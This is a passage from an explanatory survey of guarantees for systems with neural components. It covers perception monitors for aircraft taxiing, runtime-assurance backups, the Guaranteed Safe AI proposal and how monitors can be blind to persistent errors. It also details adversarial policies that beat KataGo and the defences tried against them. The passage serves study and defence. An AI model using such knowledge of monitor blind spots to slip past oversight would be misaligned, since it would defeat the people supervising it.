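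The researchers modelled the controller and the dynamics as a finite set of states. In the coarsest version, the aircraft is in the left, centre or right third of the taxiway, and its heading is left, straight or right. They first gave the controller perfect estimates. A model checker, a program that examines every state a model can reach, found no way for the aircraft to fail, so any failure in the model must come from perception.

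The analysis then lets the estimates take any value. An algorithm works backwards from the failures and rules out each estimate that would make a failure unavoidable. The result is the *weakest assumption* about perception, which a network satisfies if and only if it keeps the modelled aircraft safe.

If the aircraft is in the right third and heading right, it has to turn left, because going straight would take it off the taxiway and turning right would exceed the angle limit. The controller turns left after three of the nine possible estimates: the correct one, one that is wrong only in giving the heading as straight, and one that is wrong only in giving the position as the centre. If the aircraft is in the right third and heading straight, six of the nine estimates are acceptable.

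This requirement is weaker than accuracy, but it specifies exactly which errors matter, which the error premise leaves open. Engineers can test a network against it on labelled images. But Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that TaxiNet and its camera meet the requirement, because nobody can model the camera and the weather precisely enough. They proved the part of the argument about conventional code and left the rest to testing, or to a monitor that checks the network's estimates in use.

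The monitor can't compare the estimates with the aircraft's true position, because the system doesn't have that information. The researchers therefore computed a second assumption that refers only to the sequence of estimates. If an estimate violates this assumption, the system aborts. The monitor for this assumption has 7 states, compared with 99 in the model of the controller and aircraft. When the researchers divided the taxiway into 101 strips instead of three, the monitor had 301 states and the model had 92,709. A laptop computed this larger monitor in 82 seconds.

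The monitor can guarantee safety without access to the true position because, in the model, the starting position is known and the aircraft responds exactly to every command. The monitor's seven states match the seven combinations of position and heading that the modelled aircraft can safely reach, so the monitor in effect tracks the aircraft by adding up its movements. If a wheel slips or a gust pushes the real aircraft sideways, the monitor's record is wrong and the theorem no longer applies.

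### Measured error rates in place of the network

A guarantee for every possible sequence of estimates may be too strict, since a network rarely makes the worst possible mistake every time. Researchers can instead measure how often the network makes each mistake and put those rates into the model. Păsăreanu and colleagues did this with 11,108 images to find out how often their monitor would stop the aircraft. Their published model uses the following rates.

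| True situation | Estimated left | Estimated centre or straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position: left third | 31.9% | 68.1% | 0% |
| Position: centre | 0.2% | 96.2% | 3.6% |
| Position: right third | 0% | 39.8% | 60.2% |
| Heading: left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Heading: straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Heading: right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

The aircraft starts in the centre, heading straight. With these rates, the first estimate has about a 29% chance of making the controller turn right, mostly because the network often misclassifies a straight heading as a left one. If that happens, the aircraft is then in the right third and heading right, where the next estimate has a 26% chance of violating the assumption. Including the much smaller risk from turning left, the monitor aborts about 8% of runs within two estimates. Păsăreanu and colleagues found that the probability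 of an abort approaches 1 as runs get longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. The monitor keeps the modelled aircraft on the taxiway but may stop it long before the runway.

These calculations assume that errors are independent. The model draws each error afresh, based only on the true position or heading, and draws position and heading errors separately. Real errors often persist. Suppose a network overlooks an obstacle in 1% of images, and a crash requires three misses in a row. If the misses are independent, the chance of three in a row is one in a million. If they come from a shadow that stays in view, the chance could be close to one in a hundred. The average error rate on separate images is the same in both cases, so measuring it can't distinguish between them.

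The measured rates are also uncertain, because they come from a limited number of images. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) replaces each rate with an interval. For example, if a network makes no error of a certain kind in 200 readings, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate still extends to about 1.8%. A model checker then searches the intervals for the rates that make failure most likely. The resulting guarantee is that, with a stated confidence in the data, the system succeeds with at least a stated probability.

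In the simplest test, a simulated agent has to reach a target within 100 steps without hitting a barrier, using noisy estimates of where the target is. The method guaranteed at least a 69% chance of success from the far corner, while the agent succeeded every time in simulations under the original conditions. Part of the gap comes from the coarseness of the model's grid. In a separate comparison, reducing the width of the grid squares from one unit to half a unit raised the guaranteed probability from 3.6% to 99.98%, so a low figure may reflect a coarse model rather than a dangerous system.

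They also tested a network that estimates a car's position from noisy images in a task where the car must drive out of a valley. The guarantee was 99.91% from each of the two starting points they report. But both points are close to the goal, and the car is already moving fast. At its starting speed, it would reach the goal from the farther point in about four steps.

Peper and colleagues also estimate the probability that the error rates in a new environment still lie within the old intervals. For the agent, this probability was between 65% and 78% in four sets of runs under the original conditions, and zero in ten environments where they had added a large bias to the estimates. They excluded smaller biases, which they couldn't clearly classify as inside or outside the model. The figures are medians over all the squares in the grid, so the match could be poor in almost half of them, possibly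 including the squares where an error is most dangerous.

### Proofs where possible, tests elsewhere

If people can prove that a system works in some conditions, they can concentrate their tests on the others. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines proofs and test results to calculate a guarantee for the whole system. One example is an automatic emergency brake that must keep a car from getting too close to the car in front.

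The car measures distance with a radar, a laser and a camera, and the program uses the median of their readings. The manufacturers are supposed to guarantee that the radar is accurate if the car in front is wide enough, and that the laser is accurate if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no such guarantee. If the radar and laser are both accurate, the median is accurate whatever number the camera returns, because it either equals the radar's or laser's reading or lies between the two. The researchers proved the properties of the median and the braking code in Lean, the proof language from the previous section.

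The proof covers the 35% of simulated scenes in which both manufacturers' conditions hold, so the tool spends all its simulation time on the other 65%. After eight hours, it established with 99.8% confidence that the car keeps its distance with a probability of at least 94.59%. Eight hours of testing the whole system without the proof gave a lower bound of 91.55% at the same confidence, which the tool exceeded within fifteen minutes. In a second example, with a drone flying along a wall in wind, the same approach raised the lower bound from 99.61% to 99.81%.

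Neither example included a trained perception network. The car's simulated camera added random noise to the true distance, and the researchers simulated the other sensors' errors too. They also assumed the manufacturers' guarantees and the strength of the brakes. The examples show that the method can combine evidence correctly and save time, but a real perception network could make mistakes that the simulated noise leaves out.

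### Acting on several possible positions

The taxiing controller treats the network's single estimate as correct. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) instead has the network return a set of possible states. It uses *conformal prediction*, which chooses a threshold for the network's scores from labelled images that the network didn't see in training. The threshold is low enough that the true state passes in, say, 95% of cases, and the network returns every state that passes. A *shield*, conventional code that blocks dangerous actions, then allows an action only if it is safe in all of the returned states.

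If the network can't tell whether an aircraft near the right edge of the taxiway is heading straight or right, the shield blocks a right turn, which would be dangerous in either case. It also blocks going straight if that might take the aircraft off the taxiway. The 95% is an average over images like those used to set the threshold, so the true state could be missing much more often in rain if few of those images show rain.

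For an agent with perfect perception, Scarbro and colleagues prove that the probability of failure within n steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ,

where λ is the highest risk that the shield accepts for an action, provided that the agent starts in a safe state and always has an allowed action. With λ = 0.1 and 30 steps, the limit is about 96%, which is too high to be useful. They don't extend the theorem to imperfect perception. Although the abstract claims local safety for that case, the paper leaves the guarantee to future work, because the shield changes where the agent goes and therefore which images it meets. The images used to set the threshold may then no longer be representative.

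The researchers evaluated the new shield under imperfect perception using a model of a small wheeled robot on a simulated taxiway. They trained and tested the robot's perception network with 5,500 simulated camera images and put the measured error rates into a model checker. Compared with a shield that relies on a single estimate, the new shield generally reduced the probability of leaving the taxiway or turning too far. At the 95% setting, it also increased the probability of finishing a run. But at 99% and 99.5%, the network returned so many possible states that the new shield often blocked every action, and the robot finished less often than with the single-estimate shield.

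### ACAS Xu

Verifying the network itself is more practical when its inputs are a few measurements with clear meanings. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and researchers have studied an early version that uses 45 small networks. Each network takes five inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The program chooses a network based on the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft are at the same height. The network scores five options, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right.

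In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a program that can prove properties of such networks. Each network has 300 ReLU units, which either pass a number on or replace it with zero. Fixing which of the two each unit does turns the network into a set of linear equations and inequalities, which a standard algorithm can solve. There are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to try one by one, so Reluplex splits a unit into its two cases only when necessary. It proved, for example, that for most of the networks the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit if the other aircraft is distant and much slower. It also found inputs that violated some other properties.

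Păsăreanu and colleagues (2018) used Reluplex to check a network over whole regions of inputs around groups of known examples. They proved that the network never gives a wrong answer in 125 regions, and that it never gives one particular wrong answer in another 52. In one region, for example, it always returns "clear of conflict". These proofs cover every input in a region, including untested ones, but the regions don't cover all possible inputs. The researchers proposed adding code that detects when an input lies outside the regions and switches to a safe action.

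Whether two aircraft avoid each other depends on a long series of network outputs, how the aircraft respond, and what the other pilot does, so a proof about a single output can't establish that they will. Each output also determines which network the program uses next. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* (2022), Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed the whole loop and found collisions, even under the favourable assumptions of perfect sensors, aircraft that follow the advice at once, and an intruder that flies straight. Their result applies to the early prototype and may not apply to later versions. Researchers had already been proving properties of the prototype's networks for five years.

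### Runtime assurance

Engineers who can't verify a learned controller may still be able to verify a simpler one and use it as a backup. In *runtime assurance*, often called the Simplex architecture, the learned controller normally operates the system while a monitor checks for danger. If the monitor detects any, the verified controller takes over. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend this arrangement for vehicles and robots that use large language or vision models in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, but their paper is a research agenda and doesn't test it.

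The monitor must act while the simple controller can still prevent the accident. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 40 metres to stop, and it travels another 10 if switching controllers takes half a second. The monitor must therefore start the switch while the obstacle is at least 50 metres away. If it does, the learned controller can't cause a collision with that obstacle, whatever commands it outputs.

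But the monitor needs a correct distance. If the monitor and the learned controller both get the distance from the same network, and that network misses the obstacle, neither reacts. A separate sensor such as radar reduces this problem, as long as it doesn't fail in the same conditions as the network. The design also needs a safe state to fall back on, such as stopping, which is usually possible for an aircraft that is taxiing but not for one in flight.

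Runtime assurance works well for a learned controller with reliable measurements, because safety then doesn't depend on the function premise. It helps much less if the measurements come from an unverified network.

### What the proofs assume

A proof about a model applies to a real system only if its assumptions are true of that system. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on *cyber-physical systems* (computer systems that control physical processes). Of the labels they gave to the assumptions, 54% concerned the mathematical model, such as how it simplifies the system or how well it matches reality, and only 8.5% concerned sensing or perception.

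Some of the systems may not use cameras or complex sensors, so the low share doesn't prove that authors neglected perception. But authors stated assumptions about perception less often for safety guarantees than for claims about performance or feasibility. They also rarely stated assumptions about how the neural networks behave, even where networks were common. They usually treated a network as just another part of the model. If such a guarantee fails in use, people may not be able to tell whether the network caused the failure.

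Li and colleagues also found that many safety guarantees, like the taxiing guarantee, hold only if the system starts in a certain range of states. They cite one paper as an example of stating a sensing assumption clearly. Its proof requires that at most k of any m consecutive measurements are missing, which engineers can check on a real sensor. An assumption such as "the images in use come from the same distribution as the training images" is much harder to check, because it covers conditions that nobody has recorded yet.

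### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend these methods from aircraft and robots to AI systems in general. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose that developers of a powerful AI system should provide a *world model*, a *specification* and a *verifier*. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, and the specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Dalrymple's co-authors include Clark Barrett of the Reluplex team and Sanjit Seshia, who later worked on ScenicProver.

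The taxiing case has the same structure on a small scale. The model of the aircraft's movement is the world model, the limits of 8 metres and 35 degrees are the specification, and the model checker is the verifier. This approach requires verifying the network's output or blocking unsafe output, but not understanding the network.

The main objection is that the guarantee depends on how accurate the world model is. If the model leaves out a way the system could cause harm, a valid proof can certify a harmful system. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world, so people can obtain strong guarantees only about approximations of it. Engineers have good equations for an aircraft on a taxiway, but nobody has comparable equations for how a new drug will affect every patient or how millions of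 people will respond to an AI system's advice.

Supporters reply that the model can allow for several possible outcomes wherever people are uncertain, provided the proof covers all of them. This approach is sound, but Peper and colleagues' guarantee of 3.6% shows how weak a result can become when the model allows for too many outcomes. The proposal also accepts probabilistic guarantees, and developers could begin with narrow tasks for which good models exist.

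Another reply is that AI systems could help to write the models, which people would then inspect. An explicit model is easier to criticise than a network's weights, but a large one will still be difficult to inspect, and an error in it may be as easy to miss as an error in a formal theorem statement. Zheng and colleagues, who also want AI systems to help build explicit models of their surroundings, warn that sensor errors and unfamiliar conditions can make those models wrong, and that the rest of the system shouldn't assume they are correct.

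Dalrymple and colleagues also propose comparing the world model's predictions with observations while the system runs, and switching to a safe mode if they conflict, as in runtime assurance. This could catch many mistakes in a model of a factory or a power grid, where engineers can measure the important quantities continuously and shut the equipment down. It would help much less with an action whose harm appears only years later, when a shutdown may be too late to prevent it.

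## Experiments that remove, replace or attack a component

Experiments can measure how a neural network's errors affect the whole program that contains it, whereas proofs about such a program have to rely on assumptions about those errors.

### AlphaGo without some of its parts

Silver and colleagues (2016) tested how well AlphaGo played without its policy network, its value network or its rollouts. They rated each version on the Elo scale from games played at five seconds per move. A player with a lead of d Elo points should win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the games, which is about 76% for a lead of 200 points and 91% for 400.

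| Policy network | Value network | Rollouts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 2,890 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 2,416 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 2,177 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 2,077 |
| No | Yes | No | 1,655 |
| Yes, without search | No | No | 1,517 |
| No | No | Yes | 1,457 |

In the versions without the policy network, a much simpler pattern-based model supplied the priors.

Every part helped, but how much depended on what else the program had. The value network added 474 points to a program with the policy network and rollouts, enough to win about 94% of games against the version without it. It added 620 points to a program with rollouts alone. Silver and colleagues thought the value network and the rollouts complemented each other because the network estimated the result of strong play, while rollouts played weak moves but scored the final position exactly.

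An ablation measures how much one design depends on a part, and a different design may not need that part. Removing rollouts from AlphaGo lowered its Elo rating by 713 points, but AlphaGo Zero had no rollouts and was much stronger.

### How much search adds

AlphaGo Zero's developers also tested its network without search, always playing the move with the highest prior probability. This version was rated 3,055 and the full program 5,185. The network alone was nearly as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, which they rated at 3,144. Taken literally, the gap of 2,130 points means that the network would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

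The system's playing strength can't be divided into a share for the code and a share for the network, because each one's contribution depends on the other. The network reached its rating of 3,055 by learning from the search, and the table shows that search without good networks is weak. These results therefore don't establish Jessica Taylor's view that AlphaGo's top level, which people understand, explains most of its performance, although they seem to support it.

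The same pattern appears in KataGo, a leading open-source Go program built like AlphaZero. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimates that KataGo's network without search plays about as well as one of Europe's top 100 players. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that a search of 64 visits per move is enough to make KataGo superhuman.

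Search can help a program in training as well as in play. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jessica Hamrick and colleagues (2021) separated these effects by turning MuZero's search on or off in three places: when it chose actions to generate training data, when it produced targets for the network to learn from, and when it played after training. They tested it on Atari games, simulated robots and Go on a small board, among other tasks. Search helped most during training. Shallow searches did as well as more elaborate ones, except in the tasks that needed the most reasoning. Search alone wasn't enough for the program to perform well in conditions very different from its training.

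So a program may need little search when it runs, even if it gained much of its ability from search during training. In that case, someone who analyses only the finished program would miss the most important thing the conventional code did.

### Chess without search

In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind took this idea further in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. They trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, with 270 million weights. Stockfish, the chess program with alpha-beta search, had rated the legal moves in positions from 10 million human games, giving about 15 billion training examples. The trained network estimates how likely each move is to win, and the program plays the move with the highest estimate.

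It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. Its rating against other programs on the site was only 2,299, so the higher rating partly reflects the opponents it faced.

Stockfish's search produced every rating that the network learned from. The experiment therefore shows that a network can learn much of what a search would find, but not that a program can learn chess that well with no search even in training. The program also needed some help from conventional code, because it had trouble choosing a move that made progress when its best five all seemed more than 99% certain to win. In those positions, the researchers let Stockfish choose among the five.

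In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), Daniel Monroe and Philip Chalmers reported matching DeepMind's searchless program with about a thirtieth of the computation. Another DeepMind group, John Schultz and colleagues (2024), trained a language model on board games and found that it played much better when they added a tree search. With the search, it reached grandmaster level in chess while considering about as many moves as a human grandmaster does.

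Replacing search with a larger network makes a program harder to analyse. In AlphaZero, people can inspect the search tree to see which reply made the program reject a move. The searchless program gives only a number for each move, and any lookahead happens inside the network.

### When the two outputs disagree

A program can play perfectly even when its value network is often wrong. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) trained AlphaZero on noughts and crosses, a game small enough that the network can be checked on every legal position. The program soon played optimally, but the network valued some winning positions almost as low as certain losses. In some of these positions, the policy output still favoured the winning move.

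The largest value errors were in positions that the program had rarely or never visited in training. Training seldom reaches positions that good play avoids, so the program learns little about how to evaluate them. The disagreement between the two outputs can persist because no term in the loss function makes them agree.

Grupen and colleagues then looked for bad value estimates in larger games by making AlphaZero play the move it rated worst. In 100,000 games of Connect Four, they found 52,768 different positions near the end of the game with a value error above 1. The average squared error in these positions was 2.36, out of a maximum of 4. This average leaves out positions with smaller errors, so it doesn't measure the network's accuracy in general.

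The disagreement score is the distance between the search's policy and a second policy calculated from the values of the possible next positions. The formula for the second policy gives a move with value v a weight of e^v, which makes even perfect values look inconsistent. If one of seven moves wins and the others lose, the formula gives the winning move only 55% of the probability. A search that correctly puts everything on that move then scores about 0.59. AlphaZero's average in the difficult Connect Four positions was 0.975, so the formula may account for much of the measured disagreement. The examples of a winning move beside a predicted loss don't depend on the formula.

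Two changes to training reduced both problems. The program sometimes chose moves using the value output instead of the search, and it trained on rotated or mirrored versions of positions that the network rated inconsistently. In the difficult Connect Four positions, the average squared error fell from 2.36 to 1.29. People can therefore find and reduce such errors without examining the network's internals, at least in games where they know the right answers.

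Good results can hide these errors because the search can correct them. If the network wrongly predicts a loss but the search tries the winning move, ordinary code detects that the game is over and uses the real result. A record of wins is therefore weak evidence for the function premise.

### Strong play and perfect play

Noughts and crosses is small enough for the search to compensate for the network's errors in almost every position, but Connect Four is not. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) compared an AlphaZero-style program with an exact solver, which can compute the result of any position under perfect play. Over 60 games from three training runs, 78.5% of the program's moves matched the solver's. Every game contained at least one mismatch, the first usually within the opening two or three moves. In 56 positions reached by random moves, the program matched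 the solver only 59% of the time.

The solver ranks quick wins above slow ones, so some of the moves counted as mistakes may still have won. But the program also lost games from winning positions. In 14% of the positions that the solver rated as lost for the player to move, that player went on to win. These results then entered the training data, and the network learned to overrate such positions.

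Kong and colleagues next added the solver's choices to the policy's training and left the search unchanged. They did this in Connect Four and in Chomp, a game in which players take turns biting pieces off a rectangle and whoever takes the poisoned corner loses.

| Game | Moves matching the solver, standard training | With the solver's help | Perfect games with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 78.5% | 84.9% | 0 of 60 |
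| Chomp, 9 × 10 | 60.9% | 94.8% | 34 of 60 |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | 47.4% | 100% | 60 of 60 |

Even the program that played 60 perfect games of Chomp from the normal starting position matched the solver in only 29 of 35 positions reached by random moves. Its perfect record therefore did not rule out mistakes in unusual positions.

The results suggest that poor training targets were a large part of the problem, though Kong and colleagues caution that they haven't isolated the cause. They didn't vary the amount of search or the size of the network, and they tested only two small games. Their remedy also requires an exact solver, which nobody has for Go or chess.

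### A maze with its gaps moved

The rules of these games stayed the same between training and testing. In *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, Tamassia and Böhmer (2025) changed the environment. They trained an AlphaZero-style program to cross an eight-by-eight grid maze with two walls, each with one gap. In the hardest test, they swapped the gaps, so the program had to go right where it had learned to go left, or vice versa.

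The search code had a correct map of the new maze, and only the network was out of date. Standard AlphaZero search still failed, and more simulations hardly helped. When Tamassia and Böhmer changed the search code in three ways and kept the same network, the program found a nearly optimal route even with a small search.

The modified search has no exploration bonus, so the policy network no longer influences which branch it searches. It keeps the useful part of the search tree after each step instead of starting again, and it cannot return to a square it has already visited on the same path.

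The ban on loops mattered most. Without it, the program almost never reached the goal, whatever number of simulations was allowed in that comparison. If the network still rates the squares near an old gap highly, the search goes there and runs into the wall. Each bump leaves the program on the same highly rated square. The only penalty is the discount factor of 0.95 per step, so an estimate of 0.8 is still 0.39 after fourteen bumps. With the ban, the search has to go somewhere else and soon finds the new gap.

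Ignoring the policy network helped in some of the mazes, but much less than all three changes together, because the value estimates were also wrong. A few lines of conventional code therefore determined whether this network's errors were serious. Engineers could read that code to work out why the search got stuck and fix it.

The mazes were tiny, though, and every action had a predictable effect. In a less predictable environment, returning to the same place can be sensible, and a program can't always determine whether two situations are the same.

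### Attacks on KataGo

In the maze, the researchers moved the walls once and the program could search for a way round. An opponent in a game can keep looking for situations that the network misjudges. Wang and colleagues tested this by training a second program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker had to follow the ordinary rules of Go, and it could query KataGo's network about any position but had no access to its weights.

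The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. Training the attacker took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. Amateurs beat the attacker easily, but it beat KataGo because KataGo passed too early, which let the attacker end the game while it was ahead under the scoring rules.

In 250 of these games, KataGo's value output after its last move always put its chance of winning above 99.5%, but KataGo won only 1.2% of them. Its predicted winning margin averaged about 135 points when it was one move from losing by 86. Neural networks can evaluate such positions, since the attacker's own value network put the attacker's chance of winning at 98.6%, and the true figure was 98.8%. As Wang and colleagues suggest, KataGo's training probably included no games like these.

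A hand-written rule stopped this attack without anyone having to find out why the network was wrong. The rule prevents KataGo from passing while passing could still affect the result, which ordinary code can check exactly. With the rule in place, the attacker lost every test game, and KataGo's strength against normal opponents barely changed.

Enough search also stopped the attack. When KataGo used 8 visits per move, the attacker won 15% of games, or 88% if the attacker correctly simulated KataGo's search. At 32 visits, the attacker could no longer exploit KataGo. If KataGo passes and the attacker passes too, the game ends and the rules code supplies the true result, so the search needs to look only two moves ahead to reach a result that corrects the network's error.

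### An error that search can't see past

The researchers then trained a new attacker against KataGo with the passing rule, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training. This attack revealed a different weakness. KataGo misjudges large groups of stones that form a ring, often rating them as safe until just before the opponent captures them.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
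|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo played without the passing rule in the last two rows, but this makes little difference. At 4,096 visits without the rule, the attacker won 97.3% of games. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a good home computer, which is too slow for normal games. The 72% comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be from 58% to 84%.

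More search improves KataGo's judgement of positions with ring-shaped groups, so it doesn't help only by making KataGo less likely to build them. A Go expert on the team took ten games that KataGo had lost and selected the last position in each from which it could still have won. KataGo had chosen a losing move in all ten positions with 1,600 visits, but it found a winning move in eight of them with 500,000.

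But in five other positions, from games that KataGo had lost while using a million visits, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits. An attacker trained against stronger searches also set traps that took longer to play out. On average, the capture came 8.4 moves after KataGo's decisive mistake, compared with 6.4 moves for an attacker trained against weaker searches.

Search corrects the network's error if it reaches a position that the network evaluates correctly, or one where the game is over. When KataGo considers passing, such a position is two moves away. With the ring-shaped groups, the network can be wrong about almost every position from the current one until the capture. Because the search uses the same network to evaluate each of these positions, it keeps getting the same wrong answer.

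Averaging makes this worse. Suppose the search evaluates 100 positions after a bad move. The network returns 0.99 for 99 of them, and in the other the search has gone deep enough to reach a definite loss, scored −1. The average is still 0.97. The search will eventually visit the opponent's strong reply more often, but KataGo may have to move before the average changes much.

For the error premise, the size of an error matters less than where the network makes it. Errors that come and go from one position to the next do little harm, because the search will soon reach a correct estimate, but an error that persists along the whole line of play can remain uncorrected after millions of evaluations. The theorems about worst-case error guarantee nothing when a value on a scale from −1 to 1 is wrong by nearly 2 at the edge of the search.

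The results also concern the function premise, because KataGo's network predicts winners very well in games between strong players but is wrong about the games this attacker produces. The opponent partly determines the network's inputs, so a developer can't establish whether the premise holds by testing on ordinary games.

Other Go programs share the weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, which top human players almost never beat. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 of 15 games against a top KataGo bot on a public server. The attacker itself ranked about 17 kyu on the same server, which is a beginner's level.

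### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with ring-shaped groups. According to a comment on the LessWrong forum post *Go has been un-solved*, such positions had been too rare in KataGo's games against itself for the network to learn a general way of judging them, and its predictions for many of them changed dramatically within two months of the new training.

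The original attacker lost all 50 games against a version from May 2023 that used just 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired networks, and it won 47% of its games against the same version at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues tested this defence on later versions, along with two others. One ran for nine rounds, and in each round KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker, then a new attacker trained against the updated KataGo. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes small neighbouring areas of the board and combines the results, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

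| Defence | New attacker's win rate | Defender's visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, version of December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
| Training on attack positions, version of May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

Each defence worked against attackers the program had already faced. After nine rounds, the defended program usually beat all the attackers it had trained against. But the new attacker from the last round, trained with 26% as much computation as the program, won 42% of games even against a very large search. Another new attacker, which had not taken part in the earlier rounds, needed less than 5% as much computation to win 81% of its games when the program used 512 visits. It won only 4% when the program used 4,096 visits, so the training had made attacks harder and increased the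 computation they required.

Most of the new attacks still used ring-shaped groups but varied their size or the stones inside them. These differences matter little to people, and a beginner who has learned to defend against one version can handle the others. The network, however, seems to learn each version almost separately. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer pointed out that the number of possible variants is combinatorially large, and that which one an attacker finds first is a matter of chance.

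In a new kind of attack, KataGo gave away two stones for no reason and then couldn't recapture because of the rule against repeating an earlier position. The network has an input that marks the moves this rule forbids, so it received the correct information but failed to use it properly. The attacker won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, but did less well against larger searches.

Tseng and colleagues used the vision transformer to test an explanation from KataGo's developer, who had suggested that a convolutional network learns to judge whether a group is safe by using local patterns, and that this fails for large rings. A transformer might avoid the mistake because it relates distant points directly. It made the same mistake, however, and even lost 2.5% of its games to the original attacker, which had never trained against it. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that the problem is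 training by self-play, because an opponent with the same weaknesses is unlikely to expose them. They say a much deeper transformer or another design might still solve the problem.

Mixing the two kinds of layer may help somewhat. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports tests of such a hybrid against the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues describe a hybrid of this type as more robust than a convolutional network of similar size, but still vulnerable.

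Training on many more attacks might eventually work, since learning to resist any one of them takes little computation. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. But failed attacks would only make people more confident in the system, whereas the passing rule gives certainty about early passes. No comparably simple rule exists for ring-shaped groups, because whether one survives depends on the fighting around it.

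### Repairing one component of a pipeline

A better network doesn't always make a better program, though all these defences assume it does. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2017), Besmira Nushi and colleagues studied a system that captions photographs using three learned components. The first lists words for what is in the picture, the second composes many sentences from these words, and the third ranks the sentences to choose a caption.

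The researchers hired people online to simulate improvements to a component, for example by deleting words for objects that weren't in the picture. The rest of the system then ran on the corrected list of words, and other people judged the new caption. Some repairs improved the captions, others made no difference, and some made them worse.

Repairing a component may not improve the system, for instance because a later component spoils the better input. If the second component can't form a good sentence from the right words, correcting the words doesn't help. A repair can also do harm when the other components have adapted to the fault. Suppose a car's network underestimates every distance by two metres, and engineers have found by testing that the car stops safely if it brakes at an estimated ten metres, which is really twelve. If someone corrects only the network, the car will brake two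 metres closer to the obstacle and may hit it.

AlphaGo's designers found that the policy network that played better on its own worked less well inside the search. Engineers can replace a component that has a clean interface without rewriting the others, but they still have to test the whole program again.

This also limits how far an ablation or a repair can identify which component is at fault. In the car, the network's estimates are plainly wrong, but the correct repair has to change the network and the braking threshold together. Engineers who looked for a single faulty component and repaired only that would make the car more dangerous.

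### The same model with two harnesses

Changing only the conventional code can affect a system's performance as much as changing its network. A recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out. A language model can't play such a game by itself, because it only turns text into text. It needs a *harness*, the conventional software that gives it the state of the game, passes its actions to the game, and calls it again for the next move.

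In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness.

The Standard harness is neutral between model companies, so the foundation uses its score for like-for-like comparisons. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for managing the model's context, which is the text the model receives at each call. The record of moves and results grows over a long game, and the model can use only what is in its context. Whether it still has a clue from fifty moves ago can therefore depend on what the software keeps, shortens or drops.

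Changing the software produced the difference of 37 points, so the higher score isn't due to the model alone. But the harness contains no knowledge of how to play the games, and with a poor model it might not raise the score at all. OpenAI therefore went too far in saying that Astra "saturates" the benchmark, which treats 99.9% as a property of the model. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, went too far in the other direction.

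Both scores depend on the harness as well as the network. The Standard harness also decides what the model sees, and a different neutral design would probably give a different score. If OpenAI trained Astra to work with OpenAI's own context management, the lower score partly reflects how well the model copes with unfamiliar software.

To find out how the contributions of the model and the harness combine, researchers would need to run several models with both harnesses. If every model gained about 37 points, they could reasonably credit the harness with that amount. If only Astra did, the gain would depend on how well Astra and the harness work together. These tests don't require access to the network's weights, and a harness is ordinary code that people can read if its makers publish it.

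## What the networks compute inside

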